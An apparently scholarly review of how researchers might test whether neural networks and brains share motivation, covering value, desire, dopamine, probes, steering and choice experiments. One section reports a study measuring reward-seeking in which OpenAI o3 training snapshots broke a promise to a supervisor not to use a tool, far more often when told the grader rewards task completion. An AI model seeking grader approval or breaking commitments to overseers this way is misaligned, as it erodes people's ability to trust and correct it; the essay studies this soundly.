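# Measuring motivational convergence between brains and neural networks

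## Valuation, motivation and the tools for comparing brains with networks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program does some task well. For more than a decade neuroscientists have compared the activity inside these networks with brain activity, mostly to study perception and language, such as how each represents a photograph, a sound or a sentence. Far fewer have compared the two on motivation. Motivation here means the internal states that cause a system to pursue some outcomes and avoid others, as distinct from the choices themselves. Motivational convergence would mean that two systems have internal states that play the same role in producing pursuit and avoidance, and that these states are directed at similar outcomes.

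Vision research offers an example of a successful comparison between brains and networks. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska et al., 2025) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. The researchers ran the photographs through a neural network built for images and fitted a regression, which neuroscientists call an encoding model, to predict the response of each small patch of each person's visual cortex from the network's internal activity. On responses left out of the fitting, the predictions captured 78% of the explainable variance in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and 53% in V4, a few stages further on. Explainable variance excludes measurement noise, which no model could predict. On artificial images very different from the photographs, the predictions still captured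 61% and 39%.

No comparable result exists for what a person wants. Such a result would require a network that formed its own valuations while pursuing something and that predicted a person's brain activity while the person weighed options. Weaker results do exist. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) retrained an object-recognition network to output people's average liking for paintings. The network then predicted, better than chance, the ratings of six people who each scored 1,000 paintings in a scanner, and activity in its layers correlated with activity in their prefrontal cortex. But the liking came from human raters, and nothing in the network pursued or avoided a painting. In *Reason to Play* (2026), the internal activity of seven reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length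 before answering) predicted the brain activity of people learning to play games, but the fit was best in the occipital cortex, which is mostly visual.

Larger encoding models do not fill the gap. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) built a network, TRIBE v2, from more than 1,000 hours of brain scans of 720 people, nearly all recorded while they watched films or listened to speech. Its scores were two to three times lower for deep brain structures, including one central to reward, than for the cortex. The researchers also consider it a fundamental limitation that the model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not account for a person's actions. *VIBE* (2025), another network that predicts scans from video, did poorly in limbic areas, which are involved in emotion, possibly because activity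 there depends more on the viewer's past and bodily state than on the film. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), a "drive" signal computed from TRIBE's predictions did not predict which moments of 48 popular videos viewers replayed. This is weak evidence about wanting, because that version of the model covered only the surface of the cortex and left out the deep reward structures.

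### Reward, value, preference, desire and goal

The word "reward" has two uses, which are often confused. In psychology, a reward is an outcome, such as juice or money, that an animal will work for. In machine learning, it is a number that a training procedure computes after the network acts and uses to adjust the network. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, considers an agent that gets reward for picking up rubbish. The reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to recognise the rubbish and go after it. It doesn't follow that the agent represents the reward or wants it. Other researchers expect more capable agents to come to pursue reward itself, since doing so would score well in training. On either view, we can't tell what a network pursues just from knowing its reward.

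Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser at a particular time. Researchers infer it from choices, ratings or bids. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a common bidding method, in which people in a scanner bid for snacks under auction rules that make it best to bid roughly what each snack is worth to them.

The term "subjective value" covers several quantities. Suppose a £50 prize is worth 40 to someone on some scale. Under the simplest rule, which multiplies value by probability, a 50% chance of the prize is worth 20 to her. If the alternative is a sure thing worth 15, the difference between her options is 5. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that the literature uses "subjective value" for the 40, the 20 and the 5. A brain area whose activity follows the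 5 is doing something different from one that follows the 20. But if the alternative is worth nothing, as in some common experiments, those two numbers are equal, and a recording cannot show which one the area follows.

A preference is comparative: it ranks one item against another from some agent's point of view, on the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states. The proposal was influential, but economists have largely declined to go that far. If an agent's preferences over a set of items are complete and consistent (in particular, if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C), then one can give each item a number $u$ such that

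$$u(A) > u(B) \text{ exactly when the agent prefers } A \text{ to } B.$$

These numbers make up a utility function. It summarises the agent's preferences whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. So one can fit a utility function very well to a language model's choices and still know nothing about the mechanism that produced them.

Desire is harder to define. Someone who desires tea will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep returning to that thought, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which only accompany it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, by the appearance of goodness, or by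 the pull on attention. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with the use of a representation to drive reward-based learning.

Whether a neural network can have desires depends on which of these theories is right. If desire is a disposition to pleasure, a network without feelings has no desires. On Schroeder's view, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires if it represented and learned in the right way. The definition of motivation given above requires internal states that play a causal role, but leaves open whether those states involve pleasure or any other conscious experience.

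A goal is an outcome towards which a system organises its actions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers objects that many philosophers conflate goals with desires. For him, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with some degree of pleasure built into it. It contributes to a decision, which produces an intention. Someone can have the goal of filing a tax return by Friday without attaching any pleasure to tax returns, although presumably some other desire or aversion motivates the goal.

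### The brain's valuation regions

A few brain regions recur in studies of value. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, just behind the eyes. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews recordings from monkeys in which the activity of single OFC neurons varies with the value of the goods on offer. Some neurons respond to an odour associated with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is next to the OFC. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, reports that brain scans consistently show activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum correlating with the subjective value of options during decisions. The ventral striatum, a deep structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, receives input from dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

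The responses of those dopamine neurons resemble a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward expected before:

$$\delta = (r + V_{\text{after}}) - V_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, and $V$ is the reward still expected, before and after the event. Suppose a monkey has learned that a tone brings 4 drops of juice. When the tone sounds without warning, no juice has come yet, but the expectation rises from 0 to 4, so the error is +4. Then 6 drops arrive. The monkey had expected 4 and now expects no more, so the error is 6 − 4 = +2. In a simple learning model, the expectation attached to the tone then moves some fraction of the way towards the 6 drops received. With a fraction of one quarter, it rises from 4 to 4.5.

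If exactly 4 drops had come, the prediction error at delivery would have been zero, but the juice would have been worth no less to the monkey. A signal that tracks prediction error is therefore a teaching signal and does not measure how much the animal wants what it is getting.

The functions of these regions are not settled. Barack contrasts the theory that the OFC represents value with a rival theory that it represents the state of the current task, such as which rule is in force, with value as one component among others. Monkeys with OFC damage can still learn which new objects bring food, which is hard to explain if the region stores value. Researchers also dispute whether the brain uses a common currency, a single internal scale for comparing different kinds of goods.

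### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. It covers the whole brain in healthy volunteers, but it is slow and coarse. The response to a picture peaks about five seconds after the picture appears, so d'Ascoli and colleagues had to shift their data by that amount to align brain responses with films. Gifford and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a high-resolution collection of photographs and scans. According to *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, it divides the brain into cubes, or voxels, 1.8 mm across and samples each of them every 1.6 seconds. Even a voxel this small holds many thousands of neurons. If some of them fire more for apples and others fire more for oranges, the voxel's signal may be the same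 for both fruits.

Single-neuron recording has the opposite strengths. An electrode records a cell's electrical spikes to the millisecond, so an experimenter can see that one neuron tracks the value of the juice on the left while its neighbour tracks the value of the juice the animal went on to choose. But electrodes sample very few cells, and because they must be placed inside the brain, most of the data come from monkeys. Comparisons with networks therefore often use both methods.

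Either way, a recording shows only a correlation. To learn whether a signal contributes to choice, an experimenter has to disturb it. Barack cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the OFC while a monkey viewed one offer biased the animal towards the other, as though the stimulation had disrupted the representation of value.

### Looking inside a language model

To build a language model, a developer first pre-trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, adjusting the network to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue text in almost anybody's voice. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example conversations and rewards it for answers that people or automatic graders score highly. According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), post-training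 makes a helpful assistant the model's default character.

The researchers call such a character a persona. A short instruction can replace the assistant with another persona, including an evil one, whose choices differ sharply. People's tastes change too, but not on request or within a sentence. Any statement about "the model's preferences" must therefore specify the persona, much as a statement about subjective value must specify who is choosing and when.

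As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token. An experimenter with access to the model can record all of them exactly and as often as needed, which no one can do with a brain. Working out what the activations represent is harder.

A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from the activations. In the simplest case it is linear:

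$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{u}$ the estimate, for instance of how strongly the model prefers a task. The experimenter chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit known cases and then tries the probe on new ones. A probe can succeed for a dull reason. If a model tends to pick mathematics and turn down violence, a probe that merely detects the topic will predict its choices rather well. Gilg and colleagues put the distinction in terms of ice cream, which one may represent as cold (a descriptive property) or as good (an evaluation). Only the evaluation bears on motivation, and high accuracy alone does not show that the probe has found it.

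Steering tests whether changing the activations along some direction $w$, often the probe's weights, changes behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model runs, so that $x$ becomes $x + c\,w$. This is the counterpart of stimulating the monkey's OFC. If adding $c\,w$ makes the model choose an option more often, and adding a random vector of the same size does not, then $w$ can influence choice. It might still do so by some route other than valuation, for example by making the model more compliant with its instructions.

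### Why similarity is not enough

These tools can show that a network's activations match a brain's, but results from vision count against treating a good match as evidence of shared motives. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks. Within each comparison, the networks had the same architecture and images and differed only in how many classes they had to tell apart. Networks that sorted images into as few as eight broad classes resembled high-level visual cortex at least as closely as networks that sorted them into 1,000, both in fMRI from eight people and in electrode recordings from two macaques.

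Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel statistics matched the brain poorly, so the resemblance does depend on training. But quite different objectives produced it, and in macaque V1 the best match was an untrained network, which had no objective to share. A brain and a network can therefore have similar representations without having the same goals.

Similar choices aren't reliable evidence of similar motives either, because they can have different causes. Kable gives the example of altruism. Explanations of why one person sacrifices something for another involve different motives, and neuroeconomists have used brain data to try to decide between them. Two donors may each give £10, one out of sympathy and the other to look good. A language model may "give" the same £10 in a game because its training text is full of generous people, or because generous answers earned reward in post-training.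 In either case, the model could have an internal state that works like sympathy, but the donation alone cannot show whether it does. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the outcome is worth, or the internal state itself, and see whether the choice changes.

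## What would count as shared motivation rather than shared choices

Economists know exactly how little a finite list of choices implies about the chooser. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked when a shopper's purchases are compatible with her maximising some utility function within her budget. The answer is a consistency condition that economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If she buys basket X when she could have afforded Y, she reveals that X is at least as good as Y for her. These comparisons are transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. GARP requires that she then never buys Z when X would have cost less than she spent.

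Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only £8, so she has ranked each basket above the other. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. Had she bought 6 apples and 2 oranges on Monday and 2 apples and 6 oranges on Tuesday, her choices would not conflict, because on each day the other basket would have cost £14.

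Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, presents Afriat's theorem: a finite set of purchases avoids such conflicts, and so satisfies GARP, if and only if some continuous, concave utility function, on which more is better, would produce them. Usually many different functions would. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), the standard economic model of the consumer therefore has no testable implications beyond GARP. GARP places no conditions on what goes on inside the shopper, so a lookup table that replayed her purchases would pass whenever she does.

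Language models also pass this test, but the consistency of their choices is not evidence of whether they want anything. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, divide budgets between two goods. They scored its consistency with an index that is 1 for a perfectly consistent chooser. The shopper with the contradictory baskets would score 0.8, because her contradiction disappears if we shrink each budget to 80% when working out what she could have afforded. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 across choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. In another study Andrews cites, assigning a model a persona such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent.

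### Values that summarise and values that cause

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes two kinds of theory that use the concept of value. The utility function of economics is "preference-reflecting", meaning that it summarises a pattern of choices without specifying what produced them. In much of neuroscience, value is "preference-generating". The chooser represents how good each option is on a single scale, and an option's place on that scale helps cause the choice. Only the second kind of value could be a motivational state.

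A system can have a utility function without a value signal, as the lookup table does, or a value signal without a utility function. Sripada illustrates the second case with a well-known pattern in human choice. Suppose an employer is torn between candidate A, who has a good personality and a poor work ethic, and candidate B, who is the opposite. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A roughly halves the choices of A and leaves those of B about the same. The employer now favours B over A by about two to one, although neither candidate has changed. A standard utility function cannot capture this, but one successful model explains it with a value signal. In that model, attention moves at random between personality and work ethic, value accumulates for whichever candidates do well on the attribute being attended to, and the two similar candidates split their wins. So a high consistency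 score is no evidence of a value signal, and a low one doesn't rule it out.

Researchers dispute whether human brains contain such a scale, and Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that they do not. Correlations with brain activity may not settle the dispute, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. A chooser who goes by whichever attribute differs most between the options will often choose as though maximising utility, so brain activity can correlate with a fitted value that the chooser never computed.

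A value signal may also influence behavior earlier, during learning, rather than at the moment of choice. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, raise or lower the probability of each action according to the reward that followed. An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors this way ends up with a probability of one third for each move, but these probabilities are not estimates of how good the moves are. Sripada argues that value still plays a role in such a system, because the size of the reward determines how much each probability changes. He may be right about brains, where the reward signal and the learner are in the same head. But when a developer trains a language model, a program outside the network computes the reward. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that this kind of external reward can adjust the weights of a model trained on mazes without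 the model representing reward at all.

### What theories of desire would require of a network

The action-based theory ties desire to the actions that an agent believes will bring about the desired outcome. Without the condition about belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter. To count as desiring an outcome, a network would have to represent which actions lead to it and switch to another route when an experimenter blocks the usual one. Goldstein and Levinstein take roughly this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

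Being disposed to do what one believes will bring about an outcome may not be enough for wanting it. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. She has the disposition, but she doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers therefore require that a desire have the function of producing the action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. In a network, the natural candidate for such a function would be the effect that led training to strengthen the state.

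Pleasure-based theories hold instead that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when it seems to be the case. Galen Strawson argued that a creature that cannot act could still have desires, provided it could feel pleased and displeased. If he is right, choice data are the wrong evidence for shared motivation, and a network would need pleasure, or at least an internal state with the same causal role.

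Schroeder's theory that desires drive reward-based learning is the easiest to turn into an experiment. A network may not meet his condition during ordinary training, because what drives the learning can lie outside the network. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, so a model can then learn only within a single conversation. An experimenter would have to show that the model's own representation of having obtained the outcome changes what it does next.

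Still other philosophers identify desire with believing that something is good. Rats are a problem for this theory because they seem to want to get away from cats without having any concept of goodness. Language models, by contrast, produce judgements of what is good on request, about anything, so under this theory they would qualify as having desires rather easily.

### Wanting without liking

These theories can lead to opposite conclusions about the same animal. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex, and that animals pursued them for that pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and his colleagues believed this too, until experiments on rats forced them to change their minds.

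Berridge's group needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on the animal's choices, so they put a taste directly into a rat's mouth and recorded the movements of its mouth and face. The rat doesn't have to approach the food or decide to eat, whereas walking to a bowl and eating reflects how much it wants the food as well as how much it likes the taste. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how destroying dopamine pathways or blocking dopamine receptors changes rats' choices and food intake but may not change their facial reactions to tastes.

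Experiments that raise dopamine fit the same pattern. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, with no reliable increase in their liking reactions. Addiction suggests that dopamine and pleasure are distinct in people too. If dopamine were pleasure, people whose brains had become more sensitive to it through drug use should enjoy each dose more and so need less of the drug. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* remarks that nobody has ever thought this describes addiction accurately.

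Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are ordinarily separate. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation "apparent". In his theory, genes or learning specify certain things as rewards, and that one specification explains both why animals work for them and the emotion they feel on receiving them. This would explain why wanting and liking usually go together. It is harder to reconcile with the rats whose effort changes while their facial reactions do not, unless one treats the effect of dopamine as a special kind of learned approach behaviour, as Rolls does.

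Motivation, defined as the states that cause pursuit and avoidance, is closer to wanting than to liking. A network could therefore share a person's motivation for some outcome and have nothing that corresponds to liking it. It could also have something that corresponds to liking the outcome without sharing the motivation, and an experimenter who recorded only choices would miss this.

### The devalued juice

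Consider an agent that computes how much two juices are worth to it, $v_A$ and $v_B$, and picks juice A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

When thirsty, the agent values juice A at 3 and juice B at 2. The difference is 1, so it picks A 73% of the time. A programmer records thousands of these choices and trains a second network to reproduce them. The second network also picks A 73% of the time, and a utility function fitted to either system gives the same difference of 1 between the juices.

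Now the experimenter lets the agent drink A until it has had enough, and $v_A$ falls from 3 to 1. The difference becomes −1, and the agent picks A only 27% of the time. The imitator has no thirst to satisfy, so it still picks A 73% of the time. The experimenter has to offer the choice at once, before either system can try the unwanted juice, because even a system that computes no values in advance might learn to avoid A after a few unrewarding sips.

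A system that fails this test may still have motives. Sripada mentions habit mechanisms, which repeat an action in proportion to how often the animal has performed it. A thirsty animal acting from habit might keep choosing A for a while. Failure shows that this choice did not depend on the outcome's current value.

An imitator can also pass the test without sharing the motivation. If the programmer's records had included choices by agents already full of juice A, the imitator could have learned to pick A 27% of the time after a long drink. Some imitators have very broad training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Any language model has also been trained on a lot of text about people who have had enough to drink, so telling it that it has just finished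 two litres of apple juice and then offering it more tests what it has learned about people.

A good devaluation test therefore lowers an outcome's value in a way that the system's training data do not cover. An imitator that responded correctly to every new devaluation would presumably have to keep a running estimate of the values of the agent it imitates. That estimate would be a value signal, but it would represent what the other agent wants.

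### Belief, imitation and role-play

An internal state that tracks value may not be a motivation. For example, a system may have beliefs about value that do not motivate it. Williams gives the examples of believing that gold has value and that ten thousand deaths are worse than one thousand. A person can also believe that a friend is upset without being upset themselves.

Role-play is the hardest alternative to exclude in a language model. An actor whose character has broken a leg must keep track of the character's pain to perform it, and that representation controls what the actor does on stage, but the actor is not in pain. According to the role-play hypothesis, whatever looks like wanting in a language model is the model's representation of what its current persona, usually the assistant, would want. That representation could be stable, respond to changing circumstances and cause choices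 without the model itself wanting anything.

The table lists six criteria for motivation, with the rival explanation that each does most to exclude.

| Criterion | What the experimenter does | Rival it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to devaluation and internal state | Lowers an outcome's worth, or changes the system's state, in a way its training did not cover | Imitation |
| Trade-offs across unlike goods | Offers new combinations and checks whether exchange rates hold | Imitation, weakly |
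| Willingness to pay costs | Makes the outcome cost effort, or something else the system pursues | Belief about value |
| Causal control of choice | Strengthens, weakens or removes the internal state | Imitation without any value signal |
| Effects on learning | Checks whether obtaining the outcome makes the system repeat what it did | Imitation, and belief about value in part |
| Persistence | Changes the setting, the wording and the persona | Role-play |

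A system can meet each criterion to varying degrees. Exchange rates may hold for food and money but not for friendship. Steering may shift choices by two percentage points or by sixty.

Someone can sincerely judge a painting to be magnificent and still not cross the road to see it, so a willingness to give something up for an option is evidence of motivation rather than mere belief. With language models, it is difficult to find something whose loss matters to the model. A statement in the prompt that an option "costs 50 points" only adds a detail to the scenario. It would be better to test whether the model gives up progress on a task it otherwise pursues reliably, though this assumes that the model wants to finish the task.

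Causal control over choices is not enough to show that a state is motivational. If stimulating a state makes a system choose A, the state affects the choice, and the system is not a mere lookup table. But an actor's representation of the character's pain also controls behaviour, and so does a belief about which answer is best when somebody asks for the best answer. Persistence across settings separates motivation from role-play but from little else, because beliefs persist at least as well as desires do. A strong case would need several of these results about the same internal state.

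To show motivational convergence, the experimenter has to apply all six criteria to both systems and also find that the states that meet them are directed at similar outcomes. A thirsty person and a network trained to finish programming tasks might both meet the criteria, and so both have motivation, but their motivations would not have converged because the person's would be directed at water and the network's at passing tests.

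### Separating motives when behaviour coincides

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. If the grader rewards what users or developers want, a model that aims to do what they want will act the same as one that aims to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes these two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader.

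They could not simply put the new information in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the examiner wants. So they generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe an imaginary world, and trained the model further on them. In one version of this world the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite style. A second copy of the model reads documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in the style in question, the measure is

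$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive difference means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers use the log-odds of these rates so that changes near 0% or 100% are still visible.

The two authorities must disagree. In preliminary runs, the documents described only one authority at a time, and the models inferred the other's position. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a coding style, reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. It therefore behaved as if it respected the law, although its motive was to win the leadership's approval.

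To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known motives, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other kinds of task, it measured the user-pleasing model as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, which had to overcome an existing tendency to favour the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the result means that a small difference in the grader's favour is weak evidence of a motive to please the grader.

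The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, on a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had read the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 between the early and late snapshots. In the researchers' tests of coding style, responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less over training, so the later snapshots had not just become more easily swayed by what they read.

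The design resembles devaluation, except that the experimenter changes which choice serves a given end, not the options themselves. It shows that the model's beliefs about the grader guide its choices. Højmark and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Nobody has run an equivalent comparison on people and models together, but the same reasoning would apply to any two motives that an experiment can set against each other, such as sympathy and concern for reputation in someone who gives money away.

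### Williams's markers of valence

Williams gives the fullest list of tests for motivation-like states in language models, though his subject is valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. He sets aside whether models are conscious and asks whether they have what he calls functional valence, meaning states with the causal role of pleasure and displeasure.

His "thin" markers are minimal conditions. The system must have an internal state that differs between good and bad, comes in degrees, and rises and falls with events, as the pain of a stubbed toe does. A background belief that stubbing one's toe hurts does not qualify. The state must also respond to its triggers fairly systematically, without anyone having to ask the system how it feels.

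The "thick" markers are more demanding. Valence motivates an animal to get more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant. Some of these actions target the world, such as taking another spoonful of crumble, and others target the experience itself, such as taking a painkiller for a headache. Many theorists think valence also serves as a common currency for comparing unlike options. Williams adds "mineness", by which he means that being in pain is different from attributing pain to someone, even to oneself. Lastly, moods bias thinking. Animals and people in a bad mood attend more to threats, recall more bad events, interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically and become more sensitive to losses.

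Williams applies the markers to three 2026 studies of emotion-like and value-like directions in language models. He finds that all three meet the thin markers and that the thick ones remain largely untested. The states could be preferences, beliefs about value, beliefs about someone's feelings, part of a role, or something with no familiar name.

Williams would count a finding that the states are merely preferences as evidence against valence, but it would not be evidence against motivation. A state that reliably drove a model towards some outcomes and away from others, without being pleasant, would resemble wanting without liking. Some of his markers, especially those concerning mood, are therefore stricter than a test of motivation needs to be. He proposes four experiments but has not carried out any of them.

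In the painkiller test, a model chooses among three buttons without knowing what they do. One shifts the model's activations towards the supposedly pleasant end of a direction, one shifts them the other way, and one does nothing. If the induced state works like valence, the model should return to the first button, and do so more often when it starts from an unpleasant state. The model must write nothing between choices, or only fixed filler text, because otherwise it could infer its state from its own gloomy sentences.

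In the reward-learning test, a model explores a maze whose tiles carry arbitrary symbols. After each move, the experimenter steers the model's activations in the positive direction if the tile is "good" and in the negative direction if it is "bad", and gives no verbal feedback. If the model has learned from this signal, it should keep seeking the good tiles after the steering stops. The experimenter then swaps the signals, which should reverse the model's preferences. Williams also suggests removing the direction while a model does a task that models normally learn from feedback, to see whether it learns less.

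This comes close to Schroeder's condition for desire, and a success would be hard to explain by imitation alone, because the symbols did not appear in the training text. It is harder to rule out that the model is acting on a belief rather than a desire. Steering a model along a direction that represents "good" may work much like telling it "good move", and a model can follow such a hint without wanting anything. The test would be more convincing if the model kept seeking the good tiles even when doing so interfered with the task in its instructions.

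The persona test checks whether a model's apparent pleasures change when an experimenter steers it from one character to another. For example, a model playing a philosopher should enjoy abstract debate more than one playing an estate agent. If the signs of enjoyment change with the character, Williams takes this as evidence of role-play. If the model has feelings of its own, they should stay the same across characters.

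Gilg and colleagues have found that models' preferences depend on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin have argued that any mental states in these systems belong to the personas, in which case changing the persona is more like switching to a different subject than giving the same subject a new role. Williams replies that a fairly small set of activations seems to switch the persona, which looks more like an actor keeping a part in mind than like a human personality. This evidence seems suggestive at best. On either view, if a motive disappears when the persona changes, an experimenter can compare a person only with a particular persona and can't expect the match to hold outside that persona.

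In the **ambiguity test**, the experimenter collects passages that a model interprets positively about half the time, steers the model towards the pleasant or unpleasant end, and sees whether its interpretations shift. Researchers have long run similar tests on animals, training them to approach one cue and avoid another, then presenting a cue halfway between. A shift would be weak evidence of shared motivation on its own, because the training text is full of gloomy characters who expect the worst, and the model could be imitating one. Negative states also differ in their effects on people. Williams cites an experiment in which fearful participants made pessimistic judgements and angry ones made optimistic judgements.

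### Whether the standard is too human

One could object that this requires a network to be like an animal, when it may not need anything like dopamine, hunger or a bad mood to want something. Hilary Putnam and other functionalists held that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. They also held that quite different materials can play that role, which philosophers call multiple realisation, just as a wooden clock and a quartz clock can both tell the time.

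Shared motivation shouldn't depend on having neurons, but functionalism doesn't make matching choices sufficient for it. As Da Pelo and colleagues describe Putnam's view, two states are the same if they have the same relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The agent and the imitator in the juice example have the same outputs but differ in those other relations, since only the agent has a state that depends on thirst and influences choice. All six criteria concern relations of this kind, and none requires neurons.

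Da Pelo and colleagues would ask for more, because they hold that a model has to share some of the structure of a natural mind before it can explain how that mind works. They warn against an "ascription fallacy", in which people credit a machine with human mechanisms because its results look human. They also concede that their demand has no natural stopping point. Taken to its limit, it leads to Norbert Wiener's old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, so researchers have to choose a level of detail at which to stop.

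Williams calls this the specificity problem and thinks it may have no general solution, because the right level depends on why one is asking. A researcher who wants a network to predict activity in a person's ventral striatum needs to know whether the network computes something like a prediction error. Someone who wants to predict what a network will pursue in a new situation can ignore that, but needs to know what devalues the outcome and what the network will give up for it. The criteria have to be loose enough for the second purpose. A network without a body can't become sated with juice, but a robot's charge can run low, and a software agent can learn that someone else has already finished its task. If the agent keeps working anyway, it probably wasn't motivated by getting the task finished.

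## Choices about risk, delay and learning by people and language models

A matched choice experiment gives a person and a language model the same options, in the same words, for the same number of trials. The researcher then fits the same mathematical model of choice to both sets of answers. If the fitted numbers agree, the person and the language model handle risk, delay or feedback similarly, at least on that test, but their reasons may still differ. In the juice example, the imitator would have made the same choices as the thirsty agent until the agent had drunk enough.

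*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 20 language models and 360 Americans. All of them chose between gambles in the same three pairs. The researchers varied the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or as losses, and sometimes asked for an explanation. They also replaced the stated odds of some gambles with a list of past payoffs, such as 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0. Because a model picks its words partly at random, each model answered every version ten times, and the researchers compared the share of its answers that favoured a gamble with the share of people who did. So even a well-matched experiment may compare many people with repeated answers from one model, rather than one individual with another.

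### Turning values into choices

Most of the models that researchers fit have two parts. One assigns each option a value, and the other turns the values into probabilities of choice. The usual rule for the second part is the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of option $i$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how decisive the chooser is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at a very high $\beta$ the chooser almost always takes the option with the highest value. The juice-drinking agent followed this rule with two options and $\beta = 1$.

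For risky choices, the values often come from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. It values a gain or loss $x$, relative to some reference point such as what the chooser has now, as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, each further pound matters less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the chooser is loss averse, meaning that losing an amount counts for more than winning it. The full theory also allows for people misweighting probabilities. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, cite a standard human estimate for $\lambda$ of about 2.25 and a recent meta-analytic estimate of 1.96. Estimates of $\lambda$ from the choices of the nine language models they tested ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

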